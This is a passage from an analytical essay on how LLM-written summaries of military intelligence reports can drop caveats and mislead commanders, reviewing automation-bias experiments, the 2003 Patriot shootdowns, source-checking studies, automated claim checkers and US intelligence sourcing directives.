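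Fluent rewriting also removes clues about the writer. In Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, the computer scientist Morteza Dehghani warns that LLM text "washes away signals about who the author is". A brigade officer may know that one battalion always reports excitably and another always reports late, and allow for these habits. If the same model polishes both battalions' reports, the officer can no longer do so.

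Layout can have a similar effect. Mator, Johnson and colleagues (2026) argue in *CogSLLaM* that bullets and bold type lead readers to see authority or priority where none exists. They report no experiment of their own, and their employer, the defense contractor Leidos, is developing a tool to address the problem, but the argument is plausible. A standard military format, like that of the report on the Chinese ship, probably has a stronger effect than bold type.

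Readers are poor at telling whether a person wrote a text. In *LLM or Human* (2026), participants judged research abstracts written by people or LLMs. Of 33 judgments about LLM-written abstracts, only 3 were correct, and 20 attributed the abstract to a person. Participants suspected that an LLM had played some part in nearly every abstract, but suspecting every text equally doesn't help a reader choose which one to check.

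Readers may also accept a faulty summary because it matches what they already expect. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites an experiment in which people gave more weight to wrong AI estimates that agreed with their own initial errors. A commander who already expects an attack is therefore less likely to notice when a summary wrongly predicts one.

### How far people defer to AI advice

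In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested deference in a military task with about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Polling firms recruited members of the public rather than soldiers. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by shape and did five practice rounds with feedback. In each of the ten test rounds that followed, they had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or enemy.

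After most answers, the participants received a recommendation and could change their minds. Horowitz and Kahn varied three things at random:

- The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst.
- The description of the adviser mentioned either extensive testing and training or testing that was still under way.
- The recommendation was either right or wrong.

Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time when they had the chance. About half the recommendations were wrong by design, so roughly half would have contradicted the participant, regardless of skill. If people rarely changed an answer that the adviser had supported, they switched in a little under half of all disagreements.

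Horowitz and Kahn also gave each person an AI background score, which combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. The table shows the estimated chance that people changed their answer after receiving AI advice.

| AI background | Chance of changing the answer |
|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% |
| Middling, where the rate peaked | 25% |
| Highest | 16% |

One interpretation is that trust in AI follows a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. On this view, beginners distrust AI, people with some background overtrust it, and experts rely on it about as much as they should.

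The curve is real, but it doesn't establish that interpretation, because changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser. The supposedly distrustful beginners also changed their answers more often than the experts did. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that were for the better rose from about 50 to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased, which is better evidence that background helps.

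People were slightly more likely to change their answer after AI advice in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points. Those rounds allowed less time and hid more of the aircraft, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the likelihood of changing an answer by 1.7 points.

Everyone in this experiment chose an answer before seeing the advice. A commander who opens a summary usually hasn't yet formed a view to compare it with. Commanders could therefore defer to summaries more than these figures suggest, though nobody seems to have tested this.

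### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. In one case the system classified a British Tornado returning to base as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like Patriot's. In the other it misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. There was a person in the loop, since the manufacturer has described Patriot as automated but with a human override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

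The Patriot system's classification was in effect a one-line summary of the radar data. A crew that doubted the classification had seconds to check it, and waiting could be fatal if the missile was real. The system was also usually right, since it intercepted ballistic missiles in the other nine US Patriot engagements of that campaign.

The crews' trust in a computer was only part of the problem. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, attributes the loss of the Tornado to several problems that compounded one another. CNAS's *Patriot Wars*, a report by the Army psychologist John Hawley, likewise blames a mix of human and machine failures. Horowitz and Kahn mention an organizational practice of defaulting to the automated settings. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis combat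 system and concludes that choices about doctrine, training and certification can build automation bias into an organization. An operator in such an organization may defer to the machine by following procedure, without any personal bias.

Rejecting correct information can be just as deadly as accepting a faulty summary. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, which used the Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

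Staff officers usually have more time than a Patriot crew, and a wrong summary seldom threatens their own lives within the next minute. Organizational habits affect the two groups more similarly. If officers at a headquarters routinely brief from the summary and never open a report, a new officer will learn to do the same.

### Whether readers open the sources

No public experiment appears to have planted errors in an LLM's intelligence summary and given it to working analysts or officers. Studies of civilian users are the nearest substitute. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts such studies by whether they measure skepticism, verification or reliance. A person may doubt an answer and still use it without checking, so results on one measure may not predict results on another.

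Most users rarely check an AI's sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants using ChatGPT hovered over a source about 22 percent of the time and clicked on one about 12 percent of the time, the highest rates for any chatbot in the study. Participants were mostly satisfied with the answers, even from systems whose references were less accurate. Checking seems to be even rarer outside the laboratory. According to a Pew Research study cited in *Answer Bubbles* (2026), people clicked on a source inside Google's AI summary in only 1 percent of visits. Many of those visits were presumably for trivial questions, so an officer planning a raid would probably check sources more often.

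Surveys that ask people what they do give much higher figures. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites one by the consultancy EY, in which just under a third of users reported checking AI-generated content. In another, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66 percent of employees trusted LLM output without checking it, and more than half reported mistakes at work caused by relying on it too much.

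People differ widely in how often they check, which the averages do not show. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) gave participants six questions, a chatbot, and links to sources that were not AI-generated. The two most common patterns were opening such sources for every question (82 participants) and opening them for none (63). If checking is mainly a personal habit, the reliability of a headquarters' summaries may depend on who is on duty.

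Citations can also reassure people who never open them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people who checked the citations in an answer trusted it less, perhaps because skeptical people check more or because checking revealed problems. Some citations in the study were chosen at random, and when readers checked them, the answers earned no more trust than answers without citations. A summary with sixty source links can therefore look well supported even if nobody has opened any.

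### Soldiers who distrust AI

The best evidence against a general tendency to obey AI comes from Israel. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes an experiment in which people approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, especially if a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky and two colleagues tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, using a close replica of a real targeting system, and found no automation bias, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

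The military sample is large, but the participants knew which information came from AI. The planners in the ship case apparently didn't, and aversion to AI can't protect readers who don't know they are reading its output. Giving participants more detailed information also removed the difference in how they responded to human and AI sources. The researchers consider this an improvement because participants also evaluated the information more thoughtfully. It would be less of an improvement if the details were wrong, and LLMs can supply plausible details for almost any claim.

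The experiment also does not fit well with press reports from Gaza that operators approved targets from Lavender, an Israeli AI system, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those early reports were probably wrong, and that the approvals reflected confidence levels that commanders had agreed to accept. If they are right, people ranked well above the operators made the main decision about how far to trust Lavender.

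Senior US officers also attach conditions to their trust in AI. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about hypothetical AI systems with different features. They trusted AI more when it was precise, had a non-lethal purpose, and operated under some human control and international oversight. Lushenko argues that this contradicts claims that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. But the survey measured attitudes, and people don't always act on theirs. Summarizing reports is also a non-lethal purpose, so officers may be least guarded when AI summarizes reports for them.

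### What training can do

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the original sample who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer from the picture, the cadets followed AI advice to switch to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials, against 9.0 percent for the comparison group. The advice was correct in about half of all these easier trials, so the rates for wrong advice alone are roughly twice as high. Kahn and colleagues estimate those rates at 8.3 and 18.2 percent after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

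The paper suggests that West Point's training explains the difference but acknowledges that it can't prove this. The members of the public came from nine countries and had taken the test three years earlier, before ChatGPT made AI errors common knowledge. The cadets were students who had volunteered for a little course credit, not experienced officers.

Training does not seem to have reduced algorithm aversion, with both groups recorded as rejecting correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure is probably far too high, because it appears to include cadets who already had the right answer and had no reason to switch. The cadets had scored 77 percent in practice, so most of them were probably in that position. If only half the trials offered correct advice, the 45 percent figure would mean that they rejected almost nine-tenths of it.

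The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, while the matched public made almost no distinction. In the experiment, both advisers were wrong equally often. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' trust as well calibrated, which it would be if such descriptions were accurate. An officer who has learned to rely on evidence of testing may also rely on a vendor's unsupported claim that a system has been tested.

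Training probably works best if it makes people check the AI's output. According to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective designs encourage users to verify outputs independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A headquarters could plant a few errors in practice summaries, count how many each officer finds, and show them the ones they missed. Leaving out some facts would also test for omission errors, which the aircraft experiments couldn't do.

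### The debate inside the armed forces

In one of the strongest warnings from someone with operational experience, Clark argues that overreliance on LLMs would make counterterrorism planners worse at their jobs, because they learn by working through a plan, even if the plan proves useless. Clark cites an experiment in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed less brain activity than those who used Google or no tool, and increasingly copied and pasted. The experiment tested writing essays rather than reading summaries, so it is only indirect evidence about commanders.

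Clark would let AI draft the routine paragraphs that staffs already copy from old orders, and would rather spend money on teaching probability. That training would help an officer act properly on the words "likely, low confidence", but only if the summary still included them.

In March 2026 Defense One found scant evidence that the Pentagon was taking steps to keep AI users sharp, or even monitoring how the tools affected them. A former senior military official suggested that the pace of deployment might be the reason. The article also cites Wharton research on "cognitive surrender", in which LLM users spend less and less time scrutinizing results. The French admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's transformation command, told Defense One that users need to be able to critique what AI shows them. A lack of monitoring doesn't prove harm, but it would make it hard for the Pentagon to show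 that its users remain alert.

Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, urged troops in May to be "very careful" about using AI in the delivery of lethal force, according to AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). Other officials from the same command presented AI as a way to reduce administrative work. These positions are compatible only if staffs can keep administrative work separate from the use of force, but writing an intelligence report is administrative work that can also give commanders a reason to board a ship.

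Excessive caution also has drawbacks. War on the Rocks describes trials at the Marine Corps staff college and warns that planning teams that don't adapt their methods may make little use of powerful tools.

### What a human reviewer needs

Putting a person in the loop reduces error only if that person has time to check, access to the sources, and authority to stop the process. For errors that a reader can find only in the source, the share that review stops is

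$$P(\text{stopped}) = P(\text{opens the source}) \times P(\text{notices the error}) \times P(\text{can stop the process})$$

The second probability applies to reviewers who open the source, and the third to those who notice the error. The 12 percent in the table comes from the study of ChatGPT users, and the other figures are invented.

| Reviewer | Opens the source | Notices the error | Can stop the process | Errors stopped |
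|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has little time | 12% | 80% | 90% | 9% |
| Has time, access and authority | 90% | 80% | 90% | 65% |
| Has no access to the source | 0% | – | 90% | 0% |
| May only add a comment | 90% | 80% | 20% | 14% |

A second reviewer with little time would raise the first figure from 9 to about 17 percent if the two worked independently, and by less if each assumed the other had checked.

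Frequent requests for approval use up a reviewer's attention. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical machine that kept stopping with unexplained error messages. Operators pressed "P" to proceed dozens or hundreds of times a day. During a real malfunction, one operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses. An officer who has to approve every AI summary may also start approving automatically, so it would be better to require a proper check of the few claims on which a decision depends.

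Access to the original is harder to arrange in the military than in most offices. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, told Congress that AI "bots" had converted top secret intelligence to the lower secret level within seconds, so that drone operators could use it during the Iran war. This gets warnings to people who need them, but a reader limited to secret systems can't open the top secret original. The conversion may well remove the description of the source too, since that is often what made the report top secret. Someone with access to both versions therefore has to check the text before it is released.

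In *Trust but Verify*, Perry (2026) asks whether commanders can still override, audit and understand a model's output, and proposes treating LLMs like junior lieutenants who need constant evaluation. The comparison is useful only up to a point, because a lieutenant who wrote "bridging equipment" can say who saw it, while an LLM asked to explain the phrase may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with why it wrote it. The reviewer therefore needs to see the patrol's message rather than rely on the model's explanation.

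Officers with formal authority to stop an operation may not use it if doing so is risky for them. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) suggests that people in high-stakes work might defer to an LLM to shield themselves from blame. An officer who delays an operation over a doubt that proves unfounded will have to explain the delay, but one who follows a faulty summary can blame the summary. Commanders can make it less risky to speak up by thanking officers who stop an operation to check a source, even when the source supports the summary.

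## Checking a summary against its sources

Software can help an officer decide which claims to check by comparing a summary with its sources and flagging claims the sources don't seem to support. This can save a lot of reading, but most of these checkers look for things the summary added, so dropped caveats and changed hedges need separate tests.

### From the summary back to the report

In an invented example, a drone team files a report, and software numbers the sentences:

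> (1) At 0540 we filmed six trucks beside the grain store at grid 447 209. (2) Two were possibly carrying rocket tubes, but smoke hid most of the load. (3) The storekeeper says the trucks belong to a road crew. (4) The yard was empty on Monday.

An LLM shortens it to this:

> Six trucks are beside the grain store at grid 447 209. Two are carrying rocket tubes. The unit arrived on Tuesday.

An automated check typically has four steps:

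1. Split the summary into single claims. "The unit arrived on Tuesday" contains two of them, that the trucks belong to a military unit and that they came on Tuesday.
2. Find the passage in the source that bears most closely on each claim.
3. Ask whether the passage supports the claim. Usually another LLM, called the judge, answers this.
4. Flag every claim that the judge finds unsupported, so that a person can look at it.

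| Claim | Closest sentence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Six trucks are beside the grain store | 1 | Supported as of 0540; a strict judge would flag "are" |
| The store is at grid 447 209 | 1 | Supported |
| Two trucks are carrying rocket tubes | 2 | Flag: the report says "possibly" |
| The trucks belong to a military unit | 3 | Flag: the storekeeper says otherwise |
| They arrived on Tuesday | 4 | Flag: the report says only that the yard was empty on Monday |

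Any of these steps can go wrong. If the software treats the last sentence as a single claim about a date, it won't check the word "unit". If it retrieves the wrong passage, the judge may flag a true claim. A lenient judge may also accept the claim about the rocket tubes because sentence 2 mentions two trucks and rocket tubes. The models that checked policy briefs often made that mistake.

The quickest fix is to delete whatever the checker flags. That leaves "Six trucks are beside the grain store at grid 447 209", which would pass most checks but no longer mentions rockets.

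### From the report to the summary

The reverse check starts with the source. It lists the facts in the report and asks whether the summary conveys each one.

| Fact in the report | In the LLM's summary? | Effect of losing it |
|---|---|---|
| The team filmed the trucks at 0540 | No | The reader can't tell that they may have left |
| The rocket tubes are only a possibility | No | A guess looks like a sighting |
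| Smoke hid most of the load | No | Nobody thinks of sending the drone back |
| The storekeeper says they belong to a road crew | No | The innocent explanation disappears |
| The yard was empty on Monday | Only as a wrong date | The reader trusts an invented arrival time |

A version that did well on both checks might read, "At 0540 a drone filmed six trucks beside the grain store at grid 447 209. Two possibly carried rocket tubes, but smoke hid most of the load. The storekeeper says they belong to a road crew." It still omits Monday, which is reasonable.

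Every summary omits something, so a reverse check needs a way to tell which omissions matter. Lee and colleagues' labels for facts in company filings (headline, context or boilerplate) are a good starting point. They also prompt the model to give the exact source sentence for each fact, and to label a fact as context if it is both headline and qualifier. A military version could flag missing context only for headlines that the summary keeps. Here it would flag the smoke and the storekeeper, since both affect how to read "rocket tubes". It would need a separate rule for missing headlines, because otherwise a summary that left out the rockets altogether would pass.

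The result also depends on which model lists the facts. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) had six models extract claims from articles for this kind of check. GPT-4o found an average of 22 claims per article, with a maximum of 72, while Gemma-27b averaged 14. A summary that kept 11 facts found on both lists would score 50 percent against a list of 22 and 79 percent against a list of 14. Two headquarters can therefore compare their completeness scores only if they use the same list.

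### How accurate the judges are

Recent models judge single claims about as well as people do, at least in medicine. In *ReLay* (2026), a study of plain-language summaries of medical research, three medical annotators and GPT-5.2 judged the same 77 claims. GPT-5.2 agreed with the annotators' majority on 70 of them, or 91 percent, while any two annotators agreed with each other on 86 to 90 percent. But GPT-5.2 matched the majority on only 60 percent of summaries when judging whether a whole summary reinforced a reader's bias, and the annotators often disagreed about that too. A summary's overall slant is harder to judge than a single claim, and the summary about the village would have had the wrong slant even though its sentences were true.

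Smaller models make more mistakes as judges. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared several judges with a human annotator on 492 sentences from 100 summaries. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, disagreed with the annotator on 10 to 14 percent of sentences, depending on the benchmark, while Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29 percent. The summaries averaged about five sentences. If a judge wrongly flags one supported sentence in ten, and its mistakes are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm on 41 percent of faithful five-sentence summaries ($1 - 0.9^5$).

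Some of those disagreements may be the annotator's mistakes. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) had people review the original human labels on summaries alongside new judgments by LLMs. Reviewers sometimes sided with the LLM, and the paper concluded that fixed benchmark labels are a limited way to test checkers. Published accuracy figures could therefore be too low, though they could also overstate how well checkers would work in military use, because no public benchmark appears to test them on patrol reports.

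### The cost of false alarms

A checker's sensitivity and specificity determine how much work it creates. Sensitivity is the share of unsupported claims it flags (the same measure as recall in triage), and specificity is the share of supported claims it passes.

Suppose that a day's summaries contain 1,000 claims, of which 3 percent are unsupported, and that the checker has 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity:

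$$\text{errors caught} = 30 \times 0.90 = 27, \qquad \text{false alarms} = 970 \times 0.05 = 48.5$$

The checker misses 3 errors and raises about 49 false alarms, so only about a third of its flags are real errors. It is still worth using, because at two minutes per claim, staff could review the 76 flags in about two and a half hours, while reviewing all 1,000 claims would take 33 hours. About 0.3 percent of the claims that the checker passes contain errors, compared with 3 percent of all claims.

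The next table shows how quickly the bargain gets worse with a weaker checker, and what happens when the summaries improve.

| Unsupported claims | Sensitivity | Specificity | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 90% | 95% | 27 | 3 | 49 | 36% |
| 3% | 90% | 90% | 27 | 3 | 97 | 22% |
| 3% | 80% | 80% | 24 | 6 | 194 | 11% |
| 1% | 90% | 95% | 9 | 1 | 50 | 15% |

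In the last row the LLM writes better summaries, but the checker seems worse to its users because six flags in seven are now false. They may start dismissing flags without looking, just as the operators of the medical machine learned to press "P". Pawar and colleagues, who work at the bank BNY, recommend choosing the alarm threshold according to how much reviewing an organization can do and how serious each kind of mistake would be. A military staff could use a sensitive setting for claims about targets and a more tolerant one for claims about the weather.

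None of these figures includes omissions. If the summaries also left out 20 important caveats, a forward check would catch none of them.

### Thirty questions, six of them about certainty

A checker can ask a judge about each kind of distortion separately instead of asking for one verdict. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026) had an LLM write 30 questions for judging summaries, in five groups of six. A model answers each question with a score from 1 to 10. Software averages the scores within each group, and a small neural network trained on English examples uses the five averages to classify the summary as faithful or unfaithful.

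The group called "Certainty Calibration" asks whether the summary

- states as certain something that the source calls uncertain, tentative or conditional;
- adds confidence or precision, with words such as "proves" or "exactly";
- reproduces likelihoods accurately, for example "likely" as opposed to "possible";
- omits hedges such as "may" or "appears to";
- credits claims to the same people and evidence as the source;
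- turns a hypothesis or preliminary finding into an established fact.

Another group includes a question about omitted conditions, limitations and exceptions that change the meaning. Together, these questions cover most of what went wrong in the drone summary, and a staff could put them in a prompt today.

It should edit the questions first. A "yes" is favorable on the third and fifth questions and unfavorable on the other four, so it has to mean the same thing on all six before anyone averages the answers. Four of the six also cover only added certainty. If a summary changed "almost certainly a minefield" to "possibly a minefield", only the question about likelihoods would clearly apply. For reports written to the official US scale, a staff could replace that question with a more exact request for the likelihood terms in the source and the summary. Ordinary software can then compare the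 two.

The method's benefit is modest. When the large open model Qwen3-235B used the 30 questions to check news summaries in eight languages other than English, its balanced accuracy was 74.9 percent, compared with 70.1 percent when it was simply asked for a verdict. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing scores 50 percent. The results ranged from 65 percent for Amharic to 86 percent for Spanish, which is a concern for a force that summarizes reports in less common languages. With another open model, gpt-oss-120b, the questions raised accuracy by at most half a point in any language compared with the plain request. These figures describe the overall verdict, so they don't show how often the certainty questions detect a changed hedge.

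An older test shows that even finding the hedges can be hard. Kolagar and Zarcone used GPT-4 to label expressions of uncertainty in articles and their summaries, and experts found that only 59 percent of its first labels were right. After the experts corrected some examples for it to learn from, it reached 80 percent on two new articles. In the final comparison, about two-thirds of the uncertainty expressions in the summaries matched the kind of uncertainty in the corresponding passage, but only about half of the expressions in those passages had a match in the summaries. Some of these apparent losses may be due to labeling errors.

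### Errors that the writer and the checker share

Suppose a patrol reports "FF at the mill", using its unit's abbreviation for friendly forces, and an LLM summarizes this as "Foreign fighters are at the mill." If the same model judges the summary, it may well read the abbreviation the same way and pass the claim as fully supported. The staff would then be more confident in a mistake that could get friendly troops killed.

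A second check is most useful when its mistakes are independent of the first's. If two judges each miss 10 percent of unsupported claims, only 1 percent get past both when their mistakes are independent, but 10 percent still do when they make the same mistakes. Using another company's model should help, but models from different companies are trained on much of the same text and may share the same misreading. Giving the judge the unit's list of abbreviations is easier and would fix this error.

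Measuring how sure a model is doesn't solve the problem either. Pawar and colleagues tested 13 detectors that work without a source text. The detectors check whether repeated answers agree in meaning, the probabilities the model gave each token, or both. Depending on the test set, 21 to 56 percent of the wrong answers that a model repeated consistently had less token-level uncertainty than the median right answer. On the financial texts full of confusable names, raising the allowed false-alarm rate from 5 to 15 percent caught few additional errors. These detectors are meant for cases where no trusted source exists, so a headquarters that has the patrol's report should compare the summary with that report instead.

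### Choosing between two whole summaries

Lee and colleagues' repair procedure, Agentic Context Compression, uses disagreement between models to decide where to look:

1. Two LLMs, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each write a 20-bullet summary, using the prompt that asks for comparisons and caveats.
2. An AI agent finds claims and omissions on which the two summaries differ.
3. It searches the source for the relevant terms and reads short passages around them. It must make at least four such checks, and it never reads the source from beginning to end.
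4. It labels each claim it checks as supported, unclear or overclaiming, and each important passage as covered, partly covered or missed.
5. It selects the summary with the lower risk of overclaiming. If the two are about equal, it takes the one that covers more.

The agent must pass on the text it chooses without changing a word, because any edit is another rewrite that can lose information. In early trials, Lee and colleagues found that letting the agent edit the text tended to break the links between claims and caveats and made fidelity worse.

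The table shows the rate of decision flips for each method.

| Method | Filings | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Two models' plain summaries, merged by an LLM | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| One summary, with a prompt to keep context | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Agentic Context Compression | 19.5% | 19.9% |
| Full text, read again | 7.0% | 5.7% |

Most of the improvement on filings came from the better prompt. The further drop from 21.2 to 19.5 percent could be chance. In a separate comparison using one decision model, picking between the two candidate summaries at random gave 22.3 percent flips on filings and the agent's choice gave 20.3 percent, a difference that could also be chance. The agent helped more on earnings calls, cutting flips from 22.2 to 18.5 percent. The agent is cheap, at about $9 for all the filings compared with just under $7 for plain summaries, but a staff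 with time for only one change should start with the prompt.

On filings, plain summaries exceed the noise rate in the last row by 24.5 points and Agentic Context Compression exceeds it by 12.5, so the method removes only about half of the excess. In 300 filings, it would leave about 59 changed decisions, compared with 21 from rereading. The agent can choose only between the summaries it receives, so if both omit the same caveat, it has no disagreement to investigate and no better version to select. Some of the remaining changes may be unavoidable when a long filing has to fit in 20 bullets.

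The stock-forecasting trial showed that a summary can change a decision without making it worse. But a commander can't know in advance which changes are improvements, so even the best of these summaries shouldn't replace the source when a decision depends on it. Similarly, when a summary leads to a different decision than the source does, the commercial forecasting product runs Agentic Context Compression, and it keeps the original document if the discrepancy remains. A headquarters could have a model answer the commander's question from the full reports and again from the summary, and send up the full reports if the answers differ. This would work only for questions the staff knows to ask beforehand.

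### Copying what must not change

The safest way to protect a time or a grid reference is to keep the LLM from rewriting it. Ordinary software can copy these values from the report into fixed fields, and the LLM can write the prose around them.

| Field | Value for the drone report |
|---|---|
| Time observed | 0540 |
| Grid reference | 447 209 |
| Source of the sighting | Drone video |
| Observer's own doubt | "possibly"; "smoke hid most of the load" |
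| Analyst's likelihood | Not stated |
| Analyst's confidence | Not stated |

Software can compare these fields with the original character by character, which takes no judgment and raises almost no false alarms. The two "Not stated" entries are important because the drone team's "possibly" isn't on the official likelihood scale, and an LLM completing the form might change it to "likely" to fill the space. The field for the observer's own doubt has to accept free text, or the form will leave out the smoke, just as the battalion log left out the mist.

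Fixed fields are harder to use when a summary merges several reports. If one analyst writes "likely" and another writes "unlikely", copying can't produce a single value, so the form should list both until an analyst makes a new judgment. A correctly copied value can also be attached to the wrong fact, as the car's price was in the Thai translation chain, so someone still has to check what it describes.

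### Linking sentences to sources

Linking each sentence of a summary to its source at least shows the reader where to look. In *SummShaper*, Harrison, Evans and colleagues describe testing such links with five analysts in 2024. The Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, which works with US intelligence, hosted the project. The software numbers a document's sentences and prompts an LLM to cite those numbers in its summary. When the reader clicks a citation, the document scrolls to the cited sentence and a line appears connecting it to the summary.

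Three of the five summaries contained two planted false statements each. The analysts noticed them "in many instances", but Harrison and colleagues don't report how many. At least one was easy to doubt because it described an AI that could predict geopolitical events with 90 percent accuracy. The analysts had also agreed to evaluate the tool, which makes people more alert than they would be at the end of a night shift.

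Their complaints are probably more useful than their successes. One liked the links but found that they made the summary distracting to read. Another said that when a sentence had several sources, checking took longer because it was hard to tell which source supported which part. A third found citations that pointed to irrelevant passages. The LLM writes the links too, so they can be wrong. Software should therefore run the support test on the linked passage before showing the link.

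Harrison and colleagues expect intelligence analysts to check almost any claim against the underlying documents. Ordinary users seldom open a chatbot's sources, and it isn't clear whether a busy brigade staff would behave more like the analysts or the ordinary users. If the staff seldom open sources, adding links will do little. It would be better to print the source sentence directly under the few claims on which a decision depends, so nobody has to click. For the drone report, the reader would see "Two are carrying rocket tubes" and, on the next line, "Two were possibly carrying rocket tubes, but smoke hid most of the load."

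Links can help with omissions if the software highlights the sentences in the report that the summary doesn't cite. An officer who opened the drone report would then see the storekeeper's explanation highlighted, because the summary doesn't use it.

### Showing doubt on the page

A checker's results are useful only if readers understand them. In *Addressing Uncertainty in LLM Outputs for Trust Calibration*, Armstrong, Anderson and colleagues propose eight ways to mark uncertain passages in an LLM's summary. The team, from North Carolina State University and Virginia Tech, worked with the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences. Planchart, a team member, writes in *Developing visual conventions for explainable LLM outputs in intelligence analysis summaries* that they sketched about 150 designs and narrowed them down using analysts' comments and votes. They wanted marks that readers could grasp at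 a glance, that gave more detail on closer inspection, and that kept the text legible and worked on existing screens. The analysts preferred simple marks, such as a line through text to show it was rejected and fading to show it was weaker.

This evaluation shows what analysts like. They are good judges of whether a screen is cluttered, but the evaluation doesn't show that the marks lead them to better decisions. The team also designed a system in which three AI agents help an analyst validate a summary, but it exists only as prototypes built around an invented scenario. Planchart wants to know how different kinds of uncertainty affect what analysts do to validate information. PNNL's *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025), a report from a US national laboratory, outlines research on a similar question.

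*Highlight All the Phrases* (2025) describes earlier workshops in which civilian users wanted something similar, either percentages or ratings of high, medium and low, with colored underlines. It also examines which designs make users trust a model more. More trust is a good result only where the model is reliable, so a better test would be to plant errors and count how many of them readers catch with each design.

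Faded text could easily confuse intelligence readers, because it might mark either the drone team's doubt about what it saw or the checker's doubt about whether the summary matches the report. Planchart's team distinguished between these two kinds of uncertainty at the start of its work. If both appear as gray text, a commander may mistake a faithful "possibly carrying rocket tubes" for a software error, or a real software error for an analyst's caution. The simplest solution is to leave the source's doubt in words and use visual marks only for the checker's doubt.

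Once some sentences are gray, readers will also assume that the rest have been verified, including the 3 errors in 1,000 claims that the checker missed. An omitted caveat can't be marked gray because it isn't in the summary. The screen needs a separate place for it, such as a short list headed "Left out" beside the summary, with the smoke and the storekeeper at the top.

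## Rules for verification before a report is acted on

Even if a screen lists every caveat that a summary left out, nobody has to read the list before ordering a strike unless a rule requires it. US intelligence agencies have had strict rules on sources and uncertainty for years, and the Pentagon has principles for AI. Neither the rules nor the principles require anyone to compare an LLM's text with its sources before a commander acts on it.

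### What the intelligence directives require

The official likelihood scale is part of one of the nine tradecraft standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203, and several of the others are also relevant to summaries. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, including how old the information is. They must separate what a source reported from what they assume or conclude, acknowledge significant contrary information, and explain when a judgment has changed. ODNI also comes close to banning distortion by stating that the message a customer receives "should be the one the analyst intended to send".

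An LLM that turns "likely short of fuel" into "short of fuel" clearly breaks that standard. The standard is less useful when the LLM makes the judgment itself. If an analyst pastes in a chatbot's false conclusion about a ship's cargo, the customer receives exactly what the analyst meant to send. The conclusion would still need support from the underlying intelligence, but someone has to check for that support. Agencies uphold the standards mainly through annual training and periodic reviews of their products, which may improve future reports but can't be relied on to stop a false one from going out. The directive also covers only intelligence analysis, so it doesn't apply to a brigade's orders.

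A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (number 206), has more specific requirements. It never mentions LLMs, but much of it would help with them.

| Requirement | How it would help | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Add an endnote wherever a judgment depends on a source | "Moved to the ford overnight" would lead back to the farmer | An LLM can write a convincing endnote for a source that doesn't support the claim |
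| Cite the most original suitable source | An analyst should cite the patrol's report rather than a summary of it | Whether a chatbot's own inference counts as a source |
| Explain any substantial change to a source's description | Changing "reliability can't be judged" to "unreliable" would need a reason | The analyst may not notice that the LLM changed it |
| Keep a record of short-lived sources, such as chat transcripts, for at least a year | Investigators could reread what a chatbot told the analyst | Whether agencies treat a chatbot session as this kind of source |

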